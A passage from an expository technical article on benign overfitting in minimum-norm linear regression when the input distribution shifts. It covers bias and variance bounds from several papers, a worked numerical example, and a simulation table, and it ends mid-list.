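# Benign overfitting under covariate shift: when models that fit noisy training data exactly stay accurate on new input distributions

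## What benign overfitting is and what a change of input distribution alters

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every training label exactly, including random errors, and still predicts fresh data from the same distribution almost as well as the best possible model. In experiments from the 2010s, deep neural networks, which usually have more adjustable parameters than training examples, fit partly scrambled labels perfectly and still had respectable accuracy on new images. Textbooks, by contrast, had long used an exact fit to noisy labels to illustrate overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of its training data and predicts badly on other data.

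*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) named the phenomenon and worked out when it occurs in linear regression, perhaps the simplest model that shows it. Like most later work, the analysis assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In practice the distribution often changes, for example when photographs get blurrier or the camera gets noisier. Whether an exact fit stays harmless after such a change depends on where in the model the fitted noise ended up, so the explanation has to start with a single distribution.

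### Fitting noisy labels exactly

The n training examples come from a source distribution. Each has an input x, a mean-zero vector of p numbers, and a label y = xᵀθ + ε, where θ holds the true coefficients and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. The source covariance Σ_S = E[xxᵀ] has p perpendicular eigenvectors. The components of x along them are uncorrelated and have variances λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_p. We use these eigenvectors as the axes from here on.

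With p larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors b satisfy Xb = y. Each of them interpolates the data, which means that it fits every training label exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest. To find it, split b into Xᵀa, a combination of the training inputs, and a remainder u perpendicular to all of them, so that Xu = 0. The remainder does nothing for the fit and adds ‖u‖² to the squared length, so the shortest solution has u = 0. Putting b = Xᵀa into Xb = y gives XXᵀa = y, and therefore

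θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ is the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. It is invertible if those inputs are linearly independent.

This interpolator gets so much attention because ordinary training finds it. Shamir (2023) explains in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* that each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, so a run that starts from zero stays in their span, and if it reaches zero training error it has reached θ̂. The interpolator is also the limiting case of ridge regression, which minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + τ‖b‖², where τ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The ridge solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y, which becomes the minimum-norm interpolator when τ = 0.

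### Where the noise goes

*Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) demonstrates the mechanism by fitting cosine waves of increasing frequency to 60 noisy points around the curve cos(3x). With 50 waves, nearly as many as there are points, the noise badly distorted the fit. With 2,000 waves of equal scale, the fitted curve passed through every point but was close to zero everywhere else, so the signal vanished along with the noise. Dividing the m-th wave by m scaled down the higher frequencies, and the low frequencies then recovered the curve while the high ones fitted the noise.

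The first k eigenvectors are the major directions, and the many remaining ones, with small variance, are the minor directions. Let U hold the major coordinates of the training inputs and W the minor ones, so that XXᵀ = UUᵀ + WWᵀ. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the squared lengths of the minor parts of the inputs, and they average s = ∑_{i>k} λ_i, the sum of the minor variances. The other entries are inner products between the minor parts of different inputs, with mean zero and variance ∑_{i>k} λ_i². If there are enough minor directions of similar variance, the diagonal dominates and WWᵀ is close to s times the identity matrix. Bartlett and colleagues proved a looser version that suffices for their bounds. If r_k = s/λ_{k+1} exceeds a large enough multiple of n, then all eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie within a constant factor of s, with probability exponentially close to one.

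Substituting sI for WWᵀ gives the major coefficients as

θ̂_major = Uᵀ(UUᵀ + sI)⁻¹y,

which is ridge regression on the major directions alone, with penalty s. Nobody chose that penalty. It comes from the minor directions, and the usual term for it is implicit regularization. The ridge fit leaves residuals e = y − Uθ̂_major, and the minor coefficients work out to Wᵀe/s. On the training inputs these contribute WWᵀe/s ≈ e, exactly what was missing. The interpolator is thus a sensible ridge fit plus a correction that carries it through every noisy label.

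On a fresh input with minor part w, the correction adds wᵀWᵀe/s, a weighted sum of n inner products between the new input and the old ones. In a space with very many minor directions, two independent inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each of these products is small beside s. If the residuals are mostly noise, ‖e‖² is about nσ², and the expected square of the addition is about

nσ² · ∑_{i>k} λ_i² / s² = σ² n/R_k, where R_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i)² / ∑_{i>k} λ_i².

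R_k is an effective rank, roughly the number of minor directions that share the variance evenly. It equals p − k when all the minor variances are equal and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. The noise does little harm when R_k is much larger than n. The ratio r_k above is also an effective rank, and it is never larger than R_k.

### The theorem for a single distribution

Excess risk is the expected squared error beyond that of the best linear predictor. It has two parts: bias, from signal that the estimator misses, and variance, from label noise that it has fitted. Bartlett and colleagues take k to be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. If that k is more than a certain fraction of n, or doesn't exist, the excess risk never falls below a constant times σ². Otherwise the variance equals, up to constant factors,

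σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

The k/n is the ordinary price of estimating k coefficients by least squares, and n/R_k is the price of the correction.

Their bound on the bias was looser, and Tsigler and Bartlett replaced it with a sharp one. Up to a constant factor, the bias is at most

(s/n)² ∑_{i≤k} θ_i²/λ_i + ∑_{i>k} λ_i θ_i².

Ridge regression with penalty s would produce the first sum. The penalty shrinks the i-th coefficient by a fraction of about s/(nλ_i + s), and squaring the reduction and weighting it by λ_i gives a term of this form. The second sum is all the signal in the minor directions, because n training inputs span too little of that space to recover a useful share of the signal. These upper bounds require only a well-behaved WWᵀ and inputs without heavy tails, while the matching lower bounds require further assumptions, such as independent coordinates for the variance.

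For the excess risk to vanish as n grows, k/n and n/R_k must therefore go to zero. If the major variances and coefficients keep a fixed size, s/n must also go to zero, and the signal in the minor directions must fade. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the minor variances must be numerous and fairly even, yet their sum must be small compared with n. In a fixed infinite-dimensional space, very few variance sequences meet them all. Among variances of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i+1), Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. The requirements are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite and grows with the sample. For example, if the variances decay exponentially and a small equal amount is added to each of p directions, overfitting is benign whenever p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n but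 not exponentially small. (If it were exponentially small, so many directions would count as major that k would grow in proportion to n.) A finite but growing dimension seems to be the typical way benign overfitting arises.

The assumption that the true relation is linear deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Shamir shows that when the relation isn't linear, the major coefficients tend to those of a weighted regression in which each example's weight is inversely proportional to the squared length of its minor part. These weights make no difference if the true relation is linear, but otherwise they generally move the interpolator away from the best linear predictor, however much data there is.

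### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as the sample grows. The limit is the lowest achievable error for benign overfitting, finite but higher for tempered overfitting, and infinite for catastrophic overfitting. (In classification, the catastrophic limit is the error of random guessing.) Mallinar and colleagues used an approximate formula from statistical physics to classify kernel regression, which is linear regression on a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from the input. If the feature variances fall as a power law, i^(−α) with α > 1, overfitting is tempered and the limiting test error is ασ², which is (α − 1)σ² above the lowest achievable error. If they fall at least as fast as i^(−log i), overfitting is catastrophic.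 Any fixed positive ridge penalty, on the scale used here, makes the fit benign, but the model then no longer interpolates. Simulations agreed with the formula.

The same team trained image-recognition networks on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with some of the labels flipped. Networks trained to an exact fit showed tempered overfitting, in that test error rose with the share of flipped labels and more data did not remove the gap. When the team stopped training early on images of house numbers, overfitting was close to benign. These results are consistent with the theorem because it concerns data whose dimension grows faster than the sample size, whereas a photograph has a fixed number of pixels. They suggest that strictly benign overfitting is rarer in practice than people first hoped.

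Theorists have since extended the conditions well beyond Euclidean length and Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove benign overfitting for interpolators that minimise any of many other norms, recover the criteria above in the Euclidean case, and show that benign overfitting can fail when the norm is the sum of absolute coefficients. Other results cover neural networks and transformers, mostly in very high dimension. For example, a result for two-layer networks cited in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) requires p to be at least of order n² log n.

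### What a new input distribution changes

Now let the model go into use on a target distribution that differs from the source. Under covariate shift the distribution of inputs changes, while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Under regression shift it is the other way round: the inputs keep their distribution and the relation between input and label changes. In the linear model, covariate shift leaves θ alone and regression shift replaces it. (If the truth were not linear, the best linear predictor would itself depend on which inputs are common, and the line between the two would blur.)

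Write δ = θ̂ − θ for the error in the coefficients. On a target input x with label y = xᵀθ + ε, the prediction misses by ε − xᵀδ, while the true coefficients miss by ε. The difference of the squares is

(ε − xᵀδ)² − ε² = (xᵀδ)² − 2ε xᵀδ.

The noise has mean zero whatever the input, so the last term averages out. What remains is E[(xᵀδ)²] = δᵀE[xxᵀ]δ, with the average taken over target inputs. Hence

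target excess risk = δᵀΣ_Tδ, where Σ_T = E[xxᵀ] on the target.

Training on source data determines δ, and the target distribution determines only how the errors in δ are weighted. If Σ_T has the same eigenvectors as Σ_S, with variances λ̃_i along them, the excess risk changes from ∑ λ_i δ_i² to ∑ λ̃_i δ_i², so each direction's contribution is multiplied by λ̃_i/λ_i. If the eigenvectors differ, the sum also includes products of errors in different directions. In both cases the excess risk depends on the target only through Σ_T, so the finer shape of the target distribution and the amount of noise in its labels don't affect it. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires only that the target's second moments be finite. Since Σ_T is a matrix of second moments, the same formula holds when the target's mean is not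 zero.

Under regression shift, the target's true coefficients are θ + g, and the excess risk becomes (δ − g)ᵀΣ_T(δ − g). *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) separates out the term gᵀΣ_Tg, which depends on neither the number of source examples nor the fitting method. An exact fit therefore neither causes nor reduces this term. Under covariate shift, g is zero, so any harm must come from how Σ_T weights the errors already in δ.

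### A running example

One source distribution makes all of this concrete. It has k major directions of variance 1, with k fixed, and n² minor directions of variance n^(−1.5), so the dimension p = k + n² grows much faster than the sample. The minor variances sum to s = n² · n^(−1.5) = √n, and their squares sum to n² · n^(−3) = 1/n. The effective rank is therefore R_k = (√n)²/(1/n) = n², which is just the number of minor directions, as it should be when they are all alike. The ratio n/R_k is 1/n, and the source variance comes to about

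σ²(k/n + 1/n) = σ²(k + 1)/n.

Fitting the noise in all n labels adds about as much excess risk as estimating one extra coefficient. With s/n = 1/√n, the bound on the bias is ‖θ_major‖²/n for the major directions and n^(−1.5)‖θ_minor‖² for the minor ones, so if θ keeps a fixed length, the whole excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The example barely meets the conditions that Tang and colleagues list for that rate, including an effective rank of order n² and minor variances that sum to no more than order √n.

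In an example with n = 100 and k = 5, there are 10,000 minor directions, each with variance 0.001. Together they act as a ridge penalty of 10, which shrinks the major coefficients by about 9%. The source variance is about 0.06σ², with 0.05σ² from the major directions and 0.01σ² from the minor ones.

That last figure depends entirely on the source weights. The minor coefficients Wᵀe/s have squared length of about ‖e‖²/s, or nσ²/s = σ²√n. At n = 100 this is 10σ², and multiplying by the source variance of 0.001 gives 0.01σ². At n = 10,000 the squared length is 100σ², but its contribution to the source risk is only 0.0001σ². More data therefore improves the source predictions even though the coefficients in the minor directions get worse. A target with different variances in those directions has the same coefficients, but its predictions may not improve.

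## How changes in variance along each direction raise or lower the error

The effect of a new input distribution is easiest to follow when the source and target vary along the same perpendicular directions but by different amounts. The target excess risk is then ∑ λ̃_i δ_i². Mallinar and colleagues (2024) analyse this case, also assuming that the source coordinates, rescaled to variance 1, are independent and have light tails. In each direction, δ_i² comes partly from label noise and partly from signal that the interpolator misses.

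### What fitted noise costs in each direction

Let v_i be the i-th column of X, which holds the n training values of coordinate i, and let A_i = XXᵀ − v_iv_iᵀ be the Gram matrix of all the other coordinates. If ε is the vector of label errors, the noise adds v_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε to the i-th coefficient. A standard formula for inverting A_i + v_iv_iᵀ turns this into

v_iᵀA_i⁻¹ε / (1 + v_iᵀA_i⁻¹v_i).

The minor directions make A_i behave like s times the identity, except in the few dimensions that the other major directions take up. Since v_i is independent of A_i, very little of it falls into those dimensions. Its squared length is about nλ_i, so the noise in the i-th coefficient has variance of about

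σ² · nλ_i / (nλ_i + s)².

Here nλ_i measures how much the training inputs vary in direction i, and s is the implicit ridge penalty. In a major direction nλ_i is well above s, and the expression is close to σ²/(nλ_i), the usual variance of a least-squares coefficient. In a minor direction nλ_i is well below s, and the expression is close to σ²nλ_i/s². Multiplying by the target variances and adding up gives

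σ² [ (1/n) ∑_{i≤k} λ̃_i/λ_i + n ∑_{i>k} λ̃_iλ_i / (∑_{i>k} λ_i)² ].

Mallinar and colleagues prove that, with probability exponentially close to one, the target variance is at most a constant times this if k is below a certain fraction of n and s is at least b·nλ_{k+1} for some constant b > 1. With no shift, the bracket reduces to k/n + n/R_k.

In the major sum, only the ratio of target to source variance matters. Doubling the variance along the weakest major direction raises the error as much as doubling it along the strongest, even though it adds much less to the total input variance, because the weaker direction's coefficient was harder to estimate. The minor sum instead multiplies the target variance by the source variance λ_i, because a direction that barely varied in training also absorbed little noise.

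Directions at the border between major and minor add the most error per unit of target variance, because nλ_i/(nλ_i + s)² peaks at nλ_i = s, where it equals 1/(4s). In the running example with n = 100 and k = 5, a coefficient at this peak would have noise of 0.025σ². The major coefficients each have noise of about 0.008σ² and the minor ones about 0.001σ². A single minor direction therefore adds little error, and the danger comes from there being 10,000 of them.

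The bound would be of limited use for comparing targets if the true variance could be much smaller. Mallinar and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound, which up to a constant is

(σ²/n) ∑_i (λ̃_i/λ_i) · min{1, (nλ_i/(nλ_{k+1} + s))²}.

The lower bound matches the upper bound term by term. In a minor direction, nλ_i is at most nλ_{k+1}, so the minimum is the squared fraction and the term becomes σ²nλ̃_iλ_i/(nλ_{k+1} + s)². The corresponding term in the upper bound has denominator s². Because s is at least b·nλ_{k+1}, the two terms differ by a factor of at most (1 + 1/b)².

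If k is the smallest number that meets the condition on s, then k − 1 fails it, so λ_k + s < b·nλ_k. Every major direction therefore has nλ_i > s/b, and the minimum is at least 1/(1 + b)². These factors don't involve the target variances, so the match is equally good for every target that shares the source's eigenvectors. The lower bound also holds when the condition on s fails, so it applies even to interpolators that already overfit harmfully on the source.

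### Signal that the interpolator misses

The bounds on the bias are much less satisfactory. Without label noise, the interpolator would be the projection of θ onto the span of the training inputs, and the error would be the part of θ outside that span. The share of the i-th axis outside the span is q_i = 1/(1 + v_iᵀA_i⁻¹v_i), or about s/(s + nλ_i), which is small for major directions and close to 1 for minor ones.

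For the lower bound, Mallinar and colleagues flip the signs of the true coefficients at random and average the bias over the flips. Up to a constant, the average is at least

∑_{i≤k} λ̃_i θ_i² q_i² + ∑_{i>k} λ̃_i θ_i².

This has the same form as the sharp single-distribution bound, with target variances as the weights. Their upper bound, which requires p to be at most exponential in n, is

‖θ‖² ∑_i λ̃_i q_i,

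again up to a constant. A bound of this form follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each axis separately. The error in the i-th coefficient is the inner product of θ with the missing part of the i-th axis, so its square can't exceed ‖θ‖²q_i. The inequality is exact only if θ points along that missing part. Adding up over all p axes allows for θ pointing in thousands of different directions at once.

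The running example shows how much this gives away. With n = 100, k = 5, no shift and all the signal in the major directions, the lower bound is about 0.008‖θ‖², while the upper bound is about 10‖θ‖². As n grows, the lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the upper bound grows like √n, so the upper bound can't even establish that this example is benign on its own source distribution. Tang and colleagues point out that the looseness is there without any shift, and they prove a tighter bound. If no coefficient is exactly zero, the ratio of the lower to the upper bound is at least

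(min_i θ_i²/‖θ‖²) / (1 + λ_1/(bλ_{k+1})),

which doesn't depend on the target. It can still be tiny, because λ_1/λ_{k+1} is large whenever the major and minor directions are well separated.

For this reason, the comparison of shifts below concerns the variance. Mallinar and colleagues justify this choice with simulations in which the bias was negligible whenever the source met the conditions for benign overfitting. In the running example, however, the bias and the variance both fall like 1/n, so the bias does not become negligible relative to the variance as n grows. With k = 5, they are about equal when the signal is six or seven times as strong as the noise, and the bias is larger when the labels are less noisy than that. If the signal lies in the major directions, the bias changes only with the input variances along those directions.

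### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Multiply every major variance by α and every minor variance by β. Up to constants, the variance on the target is then

σ²(α · k/n + β · n/R_k),

and it exceeds the variance on the source by σ²[(α − 1)k/n + (β − 1)n/R_k]. A shift is beneficial if the target excess risk is lower than the source excess risk, and malignant if it is higher.

The shift is beneficial when α and β are both at most 1 and at least one is below 1, and malignant when both are at least 1 and at least one is above 1. These cases follow almost directly from the formula for excess risk, ∑ λ̃_i δ_i², which can't rise when the weights λ̃_i fall. The same argument applies to the bias.

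The interesting cases are those in which α and β lie on opposite sides of 1. The sign of the difference then depends on whether |α − 1|k/n or |β − 1|n/R_k is larger. Mallinar and colleagues set C = |(α − 1)/(β − 1)| and define two regimes:

- Overparameterization is mild if n/R_k is of a larger order than C·k/n. Most of the change then comes from the minor directions, so α > 1 with β < 1 is beneficial, and α < 1 with β > 1 is malignant.
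- Overparameterization is severe if n/R_k is of a smaller order than C·k/n. Most of the change then comes from the major directions, and both verdicts are reversed.

The word "severe" can mislead, because it describes models with so many minor directions that the noise fitted there adds very little error. The definitions require the major and minor terms to have different orders of magnitude because the theorem omits constants, which may differ between the two terms. When the terms are of the same order, the bounds don't show whether the shift raises or lowers the error.

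The running example is exactly on this border. Its effective rank is n², so the target variance is about σ²(αk + β)/n. With k = 5, doubling the major variances raises the target variance by more than removing the minor variances would lower it.

In the mild regime, a target with more total input variance can have lower error. A shift with α > 1 and β < 1 tends to raise the total variance, because the major directions usually account for most of it. The larger major variances amplify the errors in the major coefficients. But in the mild regime those errors are small compared with the noise in the minor coefficients, so the smaller minor variances lower the error by more than the larger major variances raise it. A target with less total variance can also be harder, if it has more variance in the minor directions. Mallinar and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for settings where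 the number of samples and the number of dimensions grow at the same rate. By their summary, shifts in those settings were malignant when they increased the total variance and beneficial when they decreased it.

Real shifts rarely multiply a whole group of variances by one number, but the same formula covers the general case if α is replaced by the unweighted average of λ̃_i/λ_i over the major directions, and β by ∑_{i>k} λ̃_iλ_i / ∑_{i>k} λ_i², the average of the minor ratios weighted by λ_i². A shift that raises some minor variances and lowers others therefore counts as an increase or a decrease depending on how the larger ones change.

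### A simulation with 60 examples

Mallinar and colleagues tested the reversal on synthetic data with n = 60 examples and k = 10 major directions of variance 1. The other p − 10 directions had variance 10⁻⁶, so R_k = p − 10. In one target distribution, the major variances doubled and the minor ones fell to a tenth of their original value (α = 2, β = 0.1), while in the other, the major variances fell to a tenth and the minor ones doubled (α = 0.1, β = 2). They varied p and averaged each curve over 100 runs.

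At p = 110, k/n is 0.17 and n/R_k is 0.6, so overparameterization is mild. The formula gives a variance of 0.77σ² on the source and 0.39σ² on the target with α = 2 and β = 0.1, even though the shift doubles the total input variance from about 10 to about 20. At p = 1,010, n/R_k is only 0.06, and the same shift raises the variance from 0.23σ² to 0.34σ². As p grows, the shift switches from lowering the variance to raising it where k/n equals 0.9·n/R_k, which is near p = 334. For the other target, the switch is near p = 410.

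The simulated curves cross as the theory predicts. Just beyond p = n, the target with α = 2 and β = 0.1 has lower excess risk than the source and the other target has higher excess risk. At larger p they swap. Mallinar and colleagues give no value of p for the crossings, and 334 is not a precise prediction anyway, because the formula drops constants. In this setting, though, the constants are easy to restore. The minor variances are so small that the implicit penalty barely shrinks the major coefficients, and for Gaussian inputs the average variance on the source then works out to

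σ² · k(p − k − 1) / ((n − k − 1)(p − n − 1)) from the major directions, and

σ² · (n − k)/(p − n − 1) from the minor ones.

The numerator is n − k because fitting k major coefficients uses up k of the n dimensions of noise. The denominator p − n − 1 comes from the average inverse of a random Gram matrix, which grows without limit as p falls towards n. The table compares these exact averages with the formula, in units of σ².

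| | Source | α = 2, β = 0.1 | α = 0.1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 110, formula | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| p = 110, exact average | 1.43 | 0.93 | 2.08 |
| p = 1,010, formula | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| p = 1,010, exact average | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The formula gets the sign of every change right, but at p = 110 it gives only about half the true source variance. With 60 examples, 100 minor directions are too few to make WWᵀ close to a multiple of the identity, and its eigenvalues range from roughly 0.05s to 3s. The exact averages put the sign changes near p = 232 and p = 283, well below what the formula suggests. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a shift raises or lowers the error when one term clearly dominates, but a poor guide to where the effect changes sign.

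The simulation also shows crossings at dimensions below n, where ordinary least squares has a unique solution and doesn't interpolate. At these dimensions, each direction contributes to the error in proportion to λ̃_i/λ_i, so the first target has the same error as the source when 2k + 0.1(p − k) = p, or at about p = 21. The first target then has lower error than the source until the crossing above n. This range includes p = n, where the error peaks because the model has only just enough coefficients to fit every label.

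With minor variances of 10⁻⁶, the bias is almost zero whatever the shift, so these runs do not test the loose bounds on missed signal. Mallinar and colleagues also found beneficial and malignant shifts for source variances that make interpolation harmful, and for photographs and some neural networks.

Exact formulas exist for much more general covariances if the sample size and the dimension grow in proportion. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) derives one for ridge regression when the test covariance differs from the training covariance, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also allows the relation between input and label to change. The second paper assumes that all source variances stay between fixed positive limits as the dimension grows. This excludes the running example, whose minor variances shrink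 to zero, so cruder bounds like those above are still useful there.

### How large a shift stays harmless

Now let α and β grow with n. The target variance still vanishes if αk/n and βn/R_k both go to zero, or in other words if

α = o(n/k) and β = o(R_k/n),

where o(·) means "of a smaller order than". Because the lower bound matches, the variance can't vanish otherwise. A growing β also multiplies whatever signal the interpolator missed in the minor directions, so the bias needs a check of its own.

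The condition on β relaxes as R_k grows, and Mallinar and colleagues conclude that more overparameterization makes the interpolator more robust. The condition on α doesn't involve R_k. In the simulated setting, the formula gives a minor contribution for β = 10 of 6σ² when p = 110 and 0.6σ² when p = 1,010. For α = 10, the major contribution is 1.7σ² for both values of p. The minor contribution falls because extra minor directions spread the fitted noise more thinly. The errors in the k major coefficients come from estimating k numbers with n noisy labels, so only more data or less noise reduces them.

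The protection in the minor directions has a catch, because β is a ratio. Suppose the target adds independent measurement noise of variance τ to every coordinate, as a worse camera sensor might. Putting λ̃_i = λ_i + τ into the minor sum raises it by

n ∑_{i>k} λ_iτ / s² = nτ/s.

The minor directions affect the result only through their total source variance s, not through their number. In the simulation, each added direction contributed another 10⁻⁶ of variance, so s grew with p and extra dimensions helped. If the same total were instead spread over more directions, R_k would rise, but each λ_i would fall, so β = 1 + τ/λ_i would rise almost as fast as R_k. The extra dimensions would then give no protection against this kind of noise. A larger s does protect against it, but s also acts as the implicit ridge penalty, so increasing it raises the bias.

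### How much the assumptions matter

If the source coordinates are independent and symmetric around zero, the average variance can be analyzed without assuming that Σ_S and Σ_T share their eigenvectors. This is useful because a blur filter or a new population of patients may not preserve the principal directions of the training data. Reversing the sign of coordinate i in every training input leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, but it reverses the noise error in the i-th coefficient and leaves the other noise errors alone. The product of the noise errors in two different coefficients therefore averages to zero. As a result, correlations between coordinates on the target don't affect the average variance, and λ̃_i can stand for the target variance along the i-th source direction.

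Errors from missed signal don't cancel in this way, because the implicit penalty pulls every major coefficient towards zero and so gives the errors predictable signs. If two true coefficients are both positive, their shortfalls reinforce each other when the target makes their coordinates positively correlated, and partly cancel when the correlation is negative. A full treatment of the bias therefore needs the whole matrix Σ_T, and Tang and colleagues give such a treatment.

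Independence of the source coordinates is probably the harder assumption to defend. Using the eigenvectors as axes makes the coordinates uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. In photographs of varying contrast, for example, all the coordinates of an image tend to be large or small together. The minor parts of the inputs then differ in length from one example to the next, and WWᵀ can be far from a multiple of the identity however many minor directions there are. Features computed from a few underlying measurements, such as the cosine waves of a single number in Tsigler and Bartlett's demonstration, are not independent either. The step that treated v_i as independent of A_i fails in both cases. The assumption concerns only the training inputs, though, because the target distribution affects the error only through Σ_T.

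## When interpolation stays benign for an arbitrary target covariance

Tang and colleagues bound the target excess risk without assuming that the source and target covariances share eigenvectors. Their result covers ridge regression with any penalty τ ≥ 0, including the minimum-norm interpolator.

The source coordinates also no longer have to be independent. The rescaled input Σ_S^(−1/2)x must have sub-Gaussian tails in every direction, meaning extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ + τI must also, with high probability, be at most a constant L times the smallest. These conditions allow some of the dependence found in photographs. If contrast varies by a factor of two between images, the squared lengths of their minor parts vary by a factor of four, so L is about 4. The bounds grow at most like L², so they increase by a factor of up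 to 16.

### The matrices that measure the shift

In the axes given by the source eigenvectors, Σ_T has a k × k major block Σ_T,maj, a minor block Σ_T,min, and entries that link major to minor coordinates. Σ_S has only the two diagonal blocks, Σ_S,maj and Σ_S,min. Three matrices describe the shift (in script letters, because U already stands for the major coordinates of the training inputs):

𝒯 = Σ_S,maj^(−1/2) Σ_T,maj Σ_S,maj^(−1/2), 𝒰 = Σ_S,min Σ_T,min, 𝒱 = Σ_S,min².

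The matrix 𝒯 is the target covariance of the major coordinates after rescaling them to have unit source variance in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue ‖𝒯‖ is the largest factor by which the shift multiplies the variance along any major direction, including directions that aren't source eigenvectors. Its trace is ∑_{i≤k} λ̃_i/λ_i, where λ̃_i is still the target variance along the i-th source eigenvector.

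Rotation alone can make 𝒯 large. For example, if the source has variances 1 and 0.1 along two major directions, and the target has the same two variances along axes turned by 45 degrees, the target variance along each source axis is 0.55. This gives tr(𝒯) = 0.55/1 + 0.55/0.1 = 6.05, compared with 2 without a shift. The noise error from the major directions roughly triples, although the total input variance is unchanged.

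The other two matrices enter the variance bound only through tr(𝒰) = ∑_{i>k} λ_iλ̃_i and tr(𝒱) = ∑_{i>k} λ_i². Up to a constant that depends on L and the tails, the target variance is at most

σ² [ (k/n) · tr(𝒯)/k + (n/R_k) · tr(𝒰)/tr(𝒱) ].

With an explicit penalty, s + τ replaces s in both R_k and r_k. Mallinar and colleagues proved the same expression for shared eigenvectors, but it now holds for any Σ_T. The entries linking major and minor coordinates drop out because they can at most double the error. For any covariance matrix, the squared error from two sources together is at most twice the sum of their separate squared errors.

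The bias bound is where the result improves most on the earlier one. Let B_S be Tsigler and Bartlett's sharp bound on the source bias, with s + τ in place of s. Up to a constant, the target bias is at most

B_S · ( ‖𝒯‖ + n‖Σ_T,min‖/(s + τ) ) + θ_minorᵀ Σ_T,min θ_minor,

where ‖Σ_T,min‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the minor block. The bias bound uses ‖𝒯‖ because the missed signal may point in whichever major direction the shift stretches most, whereas fitted noise spreads over all k directions and only the average stretch matters. The second term in the brackets arises because the penalty shrinks the major coefficients, and the minor coefficients then absorb the signal left over.

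The published theorem omits the final term, the signal in the minor directions weighted by the target covariance. The term appears in the proof, but the last step absorbs it into a factor that is too small. The running example shows that the term is needed if θ has a minor part of squared length √n and the target has extra variance 1/√n along that part. On the source, this signal contributes n^(−1.5) · √n = 1/n to the bias, and the published bound for the target is also of order 1/n. But the interpolator recovers almost none of the minor signal, so its true target bias is about √n · 1/√n = 1, however large n is. The omission makes no difference if all the signal lies in the major directions.

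Without a shift, 𝒯 is the identity and 𝒰 equals 𝒱. Then tr(𝒯)/k and ‖𝒯‖ are both 1, and the second term in the brackets becomes n/r_k, which is below 1 because the theorem assumes n < r_k. The final term is already part of B_S. Both bounds therefore reduce, up to constants, to the theorem for a single distribution.

### Why the target's minor variance can be concentrated

For overfitting to be benign on the source, its minor variance must be spread over many directions. Tang and colleagues find that for the target, only the overall size of the minor variance matters, so all of it may lie in one direction.

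Fitted noise affects the prediction at a new input only to the extent that the input's minor part w overlaps with the minor parts of the training inputs. In the running example with n = 100, the angle between two minor parts is typically within a degree of 90, and the minor parts of all 100 training inputs together span a space that captures only about 1% of the squared length of w. This holds even if w points the same way for every target input, because the source spreads the training inputs' minor parts over 10,000 directions, which makes them nearly orthogonal to any vector fixed in advance. If the source had only a few minor directions, the training inputs' minor parts would all lie in those few, and fitted noise would strongly affect predictions at target inputs whose minor parts lay there too.

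Suppose, for example, that every target input is a source input plus the same fixed vector m, which lies in the minor directions and has squared length 10. The target's second-moment matrix is then Σ_S + mmᵀ. The second moment is 10.001 along m and still 0.001 in each of the other 9,999 minor directions. The total over the minor directions doubles from 10 to 20, which doubles their contribution to the noise error from 0.01σ² to 0.02σ². Spreading the extra 10 evenly over all 10,000 minor directions would have the same effect.

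The finding is exact for Gaussian inputs with equal minor variances and no minor signal. Rotating the minor coordinates does not change the distribution of the training data, so on average the errors in the minor coefficients are uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. The average target error therefore depends on Σ_T,min only through its trace.

If the source's minor variances differ, the placement of the target's variance matters somewhat, because tr(𝒰) weights each λ̃_i by λ_i. In the worst case all of it lies along the strongest minor direction. The minor part of the variance bound, without an explicit penalty, is then

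σ² · (n/r_k) · tr(Σ_T,min)/s.

If r_k is much larger than n, a target with as much total minor variance as the source is therefore safe wherever that variance lies. This condition is stronger than the single-distribution requirement that R_k be much larger than n, because r_k never exceeds R_k.

The guarantee for the bias is weaker, because it depends on the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T,min rather than the trace. In the example with the added vector m, n‖Σ_T,min‖/s is about 100, so the bound allows the bias to rise a hundredfold. For Gaussian inputs with all the signal in the major directions, the average bias rises by about 1%. The bound is much larger than this average because it holds for all targets at once, including those chosen after seeing the training data. If m pointed exactly along the signal that had leaked into the minor coefficients, the bias would rise about a hundredfold.

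The variance bound holds with high probability for an arbitrary target covariance, provided it is fixed before the training sample is drawn. The bound doesn't cover a covariance chosen using the sample. An m that pointed along the fitted noise would produce an error of about 100σ², compared with 0.02σ² for an m of the same length chosen beforehand. Near-orthogonality protects against shifts unrelated to the sample, but not against someone who searches for inputs on which the fitted model fails.

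### Conditions for a rate of 1/n

The bounds give an excess risk of order 1/n under conditions that Tang and colleagues list, supplemented here by the term missing from their bias bound:

- The number of major directions k stays fixed, and R_k grows at least as fast as n².
- The total penalty s + τ grows no faster than √n.
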